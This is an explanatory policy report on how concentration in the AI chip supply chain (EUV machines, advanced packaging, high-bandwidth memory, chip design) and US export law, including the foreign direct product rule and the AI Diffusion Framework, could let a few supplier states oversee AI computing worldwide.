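# Semiconductor chokepoints as grounds for oversight of AI computing by a few states

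## The argument and the background it needs

Compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that do many calculations at once. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all of these chips, along with the memory and machinery needed to produce them. Some researchers and officials conclude that the states with legal authority over those firms, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, could oversee AI computing worldwide, and could start before every country has agreed to a treaty. Compute oversight here means monitoring who holds large amounts of compute and what they use it for, with the power to act on the findings.

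### What compute is, and why developers want so much of it

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs on a huge body of examples. Training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same job, assuming it had enough memory.

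*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got much of the growth by spending more and linking more chips together. They spend more because more compute has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, though these laws are a poor guide to which practical skills will appear, or when. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts chips and computing time at 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

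Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less equipment per copy than training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Inference still accounts for most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models at once. But training is easier for supervisors to detect, since a copy of the finished model can run on equipment too small to notice.

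Some capable systems need little compute even to train. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. They think hardware controls are best suited to dangers that come from a small number of very large models. A specialised model for designing pathogens, for example, might need too little compute for such controls to catch it.

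### One chip, from design to data centre

The H100 is a data-centre chip that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that engineers first developed for drawing images and later found well suited to AI.

Nvidia designs the chip but does not make it. Its engineers set the requirements, develop an abstract model of the circuit, and use specialised design software to turn that model into a physical layout. This work takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designers draw the layout for one manufacturing process, using a kit of technical rules that the factory supplies. A designer who loses access to that factory therefore cannot just send the same files to another.

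The factory belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across, and a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. In a process called lithography, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project the mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, wash away part of the coating, and etch the material this uncovers. The factory repeats the cycle layer by layer, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together, in hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. One of these machines weighs about 165 tons, and the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

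A processor this fast would sit idle without memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of memory chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American designers' AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

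TSMC also does the next step, advanced packaging, under the name CoWoS. It cuts the wafer into chips, tests them, and sets each good one beside its memory stacks on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI estimates that the processor leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment.

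A chokepoint is a stage of supply so concentrated that a few firms or states can stop everything downstream by refusing to supply it. Recent shortages suggest what the effects would be. Packaging was scarce from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by memory, which Epoch AI expects to stay short through 2027. In both periods, chip output could grow only as fast as the most constrained stage. The stages also differ in how much else depends on them. The four biggest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Other uses included phones, PCs and networking equipment. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, however, go almost entirely into AI, so a government that restricted HBM would affect little else. Concentration also varies between stages. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the design software market, according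 to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, while ASML has a monopoly at its stage.

The finished chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Removing that much heat requires liquid cooling and large chillers outside the building, which satellites can photograph. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

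### Why hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people

The idea of governing AI through hardware predates the present boom. Hwang (2018) observed in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that chip production is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor, and less able to escape regulation. Hwang also warned that this advantage might not last, because new methods could learn from fewer examples and so need less compute. Researchers might even look for such methods because they are worried about access to hardware.

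Sastry and colleagues turned the observation into four properties.

Compute is more *detectable* than data sets and algorithms, which are files. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection.

Computing power is *excludable* because whoever has the chip can disconnect a user. A chip running one person's calculation also cannot run another's at the same time. By contrast, once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

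Computing power is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, and legislators can write such numbers into law. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Talent is harder to quantify. Citation counts are a crude measure of a scientist's ability, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may go to find out where researchers are and what they are thinking about.

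Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*, and one that cannot expand quickly. Data can come from almost anywhere.

Sastry and colleagues grade each input to AI, and the trained model that results, on all four:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
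| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are judgements by people who favour taking compute seriously as a policy tool, not measurements, though the ranking is still hard to dispute. The properties serve different purposes, which the table does not show. Detectability, excludability and quantifiability help any government that wants to police data centres on its own soil. Only the concentrated supply chain gives some governments leverage over data centres in other countries, so the case for oversight by a few states depends on it much more than the general case for governing compute does.

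Detectability also has limits. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although no one has yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. Outsiders can see a good deal without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that relies on satellite images, permits and other open sources. The 13 large American sites in the database held about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025. Outsiders can tell roughly how much computing goes on inside a building from a photograph, but very little about whose it is or what it is for.

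### Denying access and seeing use

International networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, since each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that a state with authority over a hub gains two distinct powers. It can shut others out or penalise their use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information on whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch many.

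A state with a hub can use either power only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the task. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman test this on two cases. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages among some 11,000 financial institutions, and the United States and its European allies can both read the traffic and cut a country off, so long as they agree. On the internet, the United States has the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. It can oblige its companies to hand over information without asking its allies, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

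Chips look like the reverse case. States that control their production can deny access very effectively but see rather little of how the chips are used. Farrell and Newman did not study chips and mention supply chains only as an area where something similar seems to be happening, so applying their argument to chips is an inference. SWIFT is used every time somebody makes a payment, while TSMC handles a chip only once. The seller learns who ordered the chips and how many, but after delivery the factory receives no information about what they compute. The states could therefore keep a country short of compute, yet be unable to tell whether the chips they did sell were training a forbidden model or answering search queries.

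Oversight needs both powers, because supplier states that can only deny access have an embargo, and those that only have information can't stop a dangerous project. The cloud provider is probably the closest thing to SWIFT in AI computing, since it rents out chips by the hour and stays connected to them. Heim and colleagues note that data-centre operators already know how many chips a customer uses, which type, and when, as well as how much internet traffic goes in and out. Training and inference tend to leave different traces in these records. A chip maker receives no such records from chips that buyers install at home.

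### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the case for oversight by supplier states runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI needs a large amount of compute.
2. The essential inputs to that compute come from a few states.
3. Those states can exclude others from the inputs, mainly through export controls, laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad and that sometimes claim authority over goods from foreign factories.
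4. They can make exclusion conditional, supplying those who accept oversight and refusing those who do not.
5. Oversight by these few states is morally acceptable, and better than waiting until all states agree.
6. Their position will last long enough to matter.

Therefore the supplier states can oversee AI computing worldwide, and should begin without a universal treaty.

Much of the recent support for the early premises comes from people who want an agreement between states. Barnett finds that the concentration of supply makes it feasible to monitor the production of new chips, and considerably easier than tracing chips already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reaches the same view of production but acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. *How to Catch a GPU*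 (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for international agreements, comes nearest to the fourth premise. It proposes tracking each chip from the factory to a controlled facility, with a presumption of denial for any transfer outside the regime, so a buyer who refused oversight would get no chips. But all three were written with an international agreement in mind, and Barnett holds that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires states to verify one another's conduct. Their evidence on supply can help someone who wants a few states to go ahead alone, but it does not show that those states should do so.

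That claim is part of the fifth premise, the only moral one, which also involves the factual questions of how long a universal treaty would take and what might happen in the meantime. Heim and colleagues favour governing compute but warn that the same controls can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The other five premises are empirical, though of different kinds. One can measure how much compute a frontier model takes. Whether the supplier states can exclude others depends on law and on their willingness to accept the losses, and whether they can attach conditions depends on monitoring technology and bargaining.

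The conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who gave each an 85 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all six are true at about 38 per cent. But the premises are not independent, and one connection between them weakens the argument. Every use of the power to exclude gives those excluded a reason to build their own chips or manage with fewer, so acting on the third premise can shorten the time that the sixth depends on.

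## How concentrated each stage of the supply chain is, and in which countries

At most stages of the supply chain, market shares support the claim that the essential inputs to AI compute come from a few states. Which states matter most is less clear, because it depends on whether one counts countries or firms, and chips already in use or newly made chips.

### Scoring each stage

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A single supplier gives 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so a firm with 90 per cent of the market contributes 8,100 and its rivals together add at most 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American competition authorities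 call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, the equivalent of five or six equal firms.

The chokepoint study *Artificial Intelligence* applies the index to the whole chain, from finished models down to minerals.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
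| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The companies the public knows best are in the least concentrated part of the chain. Competition authorities could block a merger between two cloud companies, but they cannot create a competitor to ASML.

The numbers vary in quality. ASML's score follows from its being the only seller. The gallium figure comes from the US Geological Survey, while the packaging and memory shares are estimates by market research firms. The study uses revenue as a stand-in for cloud computing capacity, and it measures models by traffic recorded at OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, so its traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. The study also leaves out the squared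 market shares of suppliers too small for its sources to list separately, which makes each score a lower bound. This matters little in packaging, where the true figure can't exceed 8,200. The gallium score is a bigger problem for comparison because it is based on countries' shares rather than firms'.

Some stages have a figure for the share held by the leading firms or country, but no concentration index. Five firms make 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and five firms sell 70 per cent of the equipment for chip factories. Taiwan's share of the most advanced processor manufacturing is 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study.

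*Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of the supply of AI processors at about 86 per cent. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at just over 60 per cent. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and a count of sales can miss these. Nvidia's share alone would add about 7,400 to the concentration index on the first figure and about 3,600 on the second, so the score depends heavily on how the market is defined.

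### Firms and states

For a government that wants to control supply, the number of firms matters less than the number of other governments that can give those firms orders. But a firm can have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 137 inputs and services across 47 countries and territories, and records which ones each country's firms supply and which come from its territory. Swiss companies supply nine, but only one of those nine comes from Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four come from Vietnam. A TSMC factory in Arizona would count for Taiwan by headquarters and for the United States by location. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control on its own.

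HBM has three makers in two countries, so its concentration differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by company or by country. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the quarterly shares, in per cent. The last column groups SK Hynix and Samsung as South Korean and Micron as American.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI by firm | HHI by state |
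|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64 | 15 | 21 | 4,762 | 6,682 |
| Q4 2025 | 57 | 22 | 21 | 4,174 | 6,682 |
| Q1 2026 | 58 | 21 | 21 | 4,246 | 6,682 |
| Q2 2026 | 50 | 33 | 18 | 3,913 | 7,213 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung took a good deal of HBM business from SK Hynix. This made the market less concentrated by firm, but it became more concentrated by state because Micron also lost ground and South Korea's share rose from 79 per cent to about 82. (The rounded shares for that quarter add up to 101, so both concentration scores are slightly too high.) The change is good for buyers worried about prices but bad for those worried about a decision by the South Korean government. Counterpoint Research assigns memory to companies rather than factories, so a count by place of manufacture could give a different result. No Chinese firm appears in these figures, although China's CXMT already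 has 10 per cent of the wider market in DRAM, the kind of memory chip that HBM stacks.

Frontier AI models also come from many developers but mostly from two countries. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the concentration index for developers of these models at around 490 in 2025, which is low. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000 by country.

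### Which states can stop production

Any state whose firms are indispensable at one stage has something like a veto over new chips, though these vetoes differ in how quickly and completely they would work.

Stanford HAI reports that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC also does about nine-tenths of the advanced packaging. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so a complete stop in Taiwan would cut off most deliveries within about two months, sooner than a stop in any other country would.

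The Dutch veto is absolute in principle but would take effect more slowly, because TSMC could keep running its existing EUV machines if the Dutch government blocked sales of new ones. Blocking sales would first stop chip makers from adding capacity. If the government also forbade ASML to service machines or ship spare parts, existing production would suffer too, though market shares don't indicate how soon.

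The United States could block AI chip production mainly through its control over chip designers. Google and Amazon supply much of the compute that Nvidia does not, so if the US government ordered these three companies to stop production, TSMC would have few AI chips to make. Designers elsewhere could eventually use the idle factories, but developing a leading design takes a year or longer. The US government also claims legal authority over goods made in foreign factories, which adds to its power but is not reflected in market shares.

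South Korea alone could cut off most, but not all, of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped selling it, the US company Micron could still supply about 18 per cent of the present total, and AI chip output would fall to roughly a fifth of its current level unless designers managed with less memory per chip. The United States would have authority over the remaining HBM, so the two countries could cut off the supply completely only by acting together.

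In these data, Japan does not control any stage alone. Its companies are important in equipment and materials, but the figures for those stages combine five firms, and Japan would need other governments to join it in any oversight effort. This conclusion is weaker than the others because a broad category can hide a monopoly on one product. For example, a single figure for all lithography machines would hide ASML's monopoly on EUV machines.

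A state may be well placed to stop the world's chip production but not to shut out a single country, or the reverse. If the Netherlands alone refused to sell EUV machines to a country, that country couldn't make the most advanced chips, but it could still buy them from Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes on machines that ASML has already delivered. Depriving the country of compute would also require the United States and Taiwan to refuse it finished chips. If they did so while the Netherlands kept selling it machines, the country could start building its own factories. Excluding it therefore requires the states at both ends of the chain to take part. The Dutch could try to make TSMC cut the country off by threatening to withhold machines, but that would risk the whole world's supply to punish one buyer.

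### New chips and chips already installed

All these vetoes apply to chips not yet made, and refusing further sales does not disable chips already sold.

How much this matters depends on how fast the installed total is growing. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that available AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70 per cent of today's compute was added in the past year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, looks at the compute sold each quarter and finds slower growth since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at this slower rate, compute added in the past year would make up 60 per cent of it. At either rate, whoever controls new supply controls most of the compute that will exist a year or two from now.

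If suppliers cut off a country with a tenth of the world's compute and no chip industry of its own, and everyone else's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country's share would fall below 2 per cent in two years. It would still have its original chips. Stanford HAI puts global capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so a tenth would be about 1.7 million, and a frontier training run may need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The cut-off would keep the country from matching later models but would do little to stop it from training another one like today's, which is a serious gap if today's models are already dangerous enough to need oversight.

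Once chips are installed, power over them lies with the company that owns them, the government that can give that company orders, and the government of the place where the chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI also notes that most frontier developers train and run their models on chips they do not own. The owners of those chips can cut off a developer's access, which TSMC and ASML cannot do.

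### Where the compute is

The most recent data on where AI chips end up comes from customs records. TSMC and others package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on their way to a data centre and appear in these records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, share the remaining 18 per cent or so.

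The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the journalist 何 in Taiwan (2026), reports from the same research that the United States took 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips but 10 per cent by computing power, which implies that the average AI chip in China has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

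An older method is to look for large computing clusters directly. Using a database of these clusters, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because the database covers only verified systems and outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure. Customs records cover legal trade well but smuggled chips poorly. These two very different methods both put the American share near three-quarters, which is good evidence for that figure, but the Chinese share is less certain.

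The gap looks wider still between individual sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) describes a list of more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, finished or under construction in July 2026, three of them Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

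National shares of AI compute are little help in understanding the many countries that have almost none. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) took a census of the largest providers' "cloud regions", which are groups of data centres offered to customers as one location. They used it to find out what kind of GPU computing each country hosted. "Compute North" countries host compute suited to developing models, "Compute South" countries host compute better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud AI compute. The researchers then interviewed experts about possible reasons for the pattern.

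The census maps AI compute by country because a state with AI compute on its territory is probably better placed to impose rules on AI systems than a state without it. It serves that purpose fairly well, but it leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2. It also sorts countries by the kind of compute they host, not the amount, so the United States can share a category with places that have a tiny fraction of its capacity.

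Some writers doubt that hosting data centres gives a country much power. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, argues that authority lies with whoever owns the machines. It cites Brazil, which has a strong data protection law, and India, which requires companies to store data locally, yet both still depend on American companies for processing power. Africa, with about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, has even less to regulate. The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different powers in mind. A host government can inspect a building or cut off its electricity, whoever owns it, but it cannot make a foreign company build there or stay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many are open to remote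 customers through the cloud.

The United States is the only supplier state well placed to see how AI chips are used, because it hosts most of the compute and its companies own most of it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can do a great deal to prevent new chips from being made, but they have no direct means of seeing what happens on chips already running, most of which are in America. An oversight scheme run by the supplier states would therefore start out dependent on Washington for most of its information.

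### From market share to leverage

A state has leverage over its customers when it is hard to replace at a particular step in the supply chain, and total sales are a poor guide to that. China is the biggest exporter of AI-related goods by value, with 18 per cent of the world total against Taiwan's 12, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Yet it is Taiwan that could halt the production of AI chips.

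*Artificial Intelligence* separates two ways in which a supplier can hurt a buyer. One is to charge more. How much this hurts depends on the input's share of the product's cost:

θ = p × x ÷ C

Here p is the input's price, x is the amount used in each unit of the product, C is the total cost of that unit, and θ = px/C is the input's share of that cost. A 1 per cent rise in p raises C by about θ per cent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. A tenfold increase in its price would then add 0.9 per cent to the cost of the chip, and the buyer would pay it. When an input's cost share is this small, the only serious threat a supplier can make is to withhold it. If no gallium is available and nothing can replace it, the buyer can't get the chip at any price.

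The study makes this argument about minerals, but it doesn't apply to every stage of the supply chain. Memory makes up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, so doubling memory prices would raise that cost by about two-thirds. South Korean firms can therefore put pressure on buyers gradually by raising prices. The South Korean government could in principle tax HBM exports to countries that refuse inspections and raise the tax until they agree. Threatening to withhold supply is cruder, and a government that does so has to convince buyers that it would give up the sales.

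The HHI also doesn't measure how long a buyer would take to find a replacement. Gallium scores higher than packaging, but refineries outside China could recover it from aluminium ore they already process. This would require investment but no new mine, and one assessment cited in *Artificial Intelligence* puts the potential supply from existing ore and zinc streams at five times current production. The markets for gallium and EUV machines both score close to 10,000, but EUV machines took decades to develop.

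Leverage also depends on how much a stoppage would harm the state that imposes it. The American research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which US officials and people from chip-dependent industries worked through the loss of Taiwan's chips after a Chinese attempt at unification. They generally found no good short-term responses. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that the advantage goes to whichever countries can best withstand such a disruption. By that measure the United States is better placed than China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply. But the United States is still vulnerable. China supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), and could withhold minerals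 in retaliation. And if Taiwan ever cut off chip supplies to everyone, the United States would lose the most compute, because it now receives more than three-quarters of the new supply.

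## How export law reaches chips in other countries

Taiwan fabricates most AI chips and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print their circuits, but the United States sets most of the rules on who may buy them. American export law applies to certain goods wherever they are, so a chip can fall under it without ever being in the United States. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply this law to most civilian technology.

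### From a list to a licence

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, in which each type of goods, software or technology has its own code. AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers built around them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

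1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips suited to data centres. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the limits BIS set in 2023 cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The second test makes it harder to assemble the same computing power from smaller chips. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first limit.

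Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the important one for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. It includes China, and the chip rules treat Macau like China. If the chip and the destination together require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. BIS nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it may agree and attach conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adopted case-by-case review for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

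Under end-use controls, an exporter that has "knowledge" that its goods will serve a restricted purpose may need a licence even for a destination that normally requires none. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so declining to ask questions is not a defence.

The Entity List, by contrast, names particular companies and organisations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes a batch of additions that included two firms in Malaysia and one in Singapore. Supplying them with any item covered by the regulations, however ordinary, now requires a licence, and BIS presumes denial with a few exceptions. A listed company can get around the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS extended the list to affiliates in 2025, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User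 Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension for a year from that November.

### Foreign chips under American jurisdiction

These controls cover only items "subject to" the regulations. Goods of American origin qualify wherever they are. Foreign goods can qualify because they contain enough controlled American parts, usually more than 25 per cent by value. But a chip from Taiwan may contain no American parts at all, and for such cases BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which concerns how someone made the item. For AI chips it involves three tests:

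1. The item is of a listed kind, such as a 3A090 chip.
2. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
3. It is going to a destination that the rule covers.

An item that meets all three tests is subject to the regulations, even if a foreign company designed it, made it and sold it to another foreign company. The second test excludes almost no leading-edge chips, because chip makers everywhere depend on American design software or factory equipment. The third, on destination, no longer excludes any AI chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended the test to cover the whole world, and BIS kept that change when it rescinded most of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even when a chip is subject to the regulations, its sale may not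 need a licence, which depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

American export law can apply even to Chinese chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export controls. Huawei designs the chips in China, but BIS thought they had probably been made using American technology without the required licence.

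BIS has extended the same idea to chipmaking equipment. In its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made machines. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) adds that the rule created or revised list entries for high-bandwidth memory. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exemptions as a reward for countries that adopt their own controls in line with American policy. Dutch export law therefore largely governs ASML sales that BIS would otherwise claim the right to license. The threat of American jurisdiction helped bring about the rules that the Dutch and Japanese governments now enforce.

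### Why TSMC and ASML comply

BIS can punish companies in Taiwan or the Netherlands that need something from the United States, even though it has no police there. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges as possible penalties for violations. A chip maker that lost those privileges could not lawfully receive American machines, spare parts or design software, and its factories would deteriorate. ASML also depends on the United States, because a subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light sources for its EUV machines. When BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

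TSMC also has a commercial reason to comply with US export law. Its largest AI customers are American companies that BIS can regulate directly, and losing them would hurt its business more than any Chinese order would help it.

But the heaviest penalty is hard to use against the most important firms. If BIS cut TSMC off from American equipment, it would also stop the production of Nvidia's chips, so a fine is a more believable threat. Against a small trading company in Singapore, the Entity List is the more believable threat, because listing the company would harm almost no one in America.

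BIS also makes foreign firms do some of the checking. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory or packaging company has to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. It can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer. A designer who wants TSMC to make a chip may therefore first have to satisfy TSMC that it isn't a controlled data-centre chip.

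### From the October 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Framework

The present system began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that BIS targeted the whole country because Chinese policy joins military and civilian industry so closely that controls on military buyers alone would have been ineffective. A year later, BIS revised the chip limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. From then on, companies headquartered in China also needed a licence for AI chips they installed in other countries.

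In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences for AI chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement depending on the buyer's location.

The first group consisted of the United States and fewer than twenty close partners, including all the other main supplier states: the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Buyers there could get chips largely without licences. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra, some still had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to countries outside the group or rent them out to users there over the internet. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS was to receive the certificate before the chips left.

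Most countries, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Poland and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle group. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or roughly one large cluster for training frontier models. BIS would generally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it.

A government could double its cap, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Companies could also build outside the cap. One that met BIS's security requirements could become a "national validated end user" and install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. A company headquartered in a first-group country could apply for "universal" status, which let it build abroad without a licence for each shipment. It had to keep at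 least 75 per cent of its AI compute in first-group countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap.

The third group consisted of China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS would refuse them almost everything.

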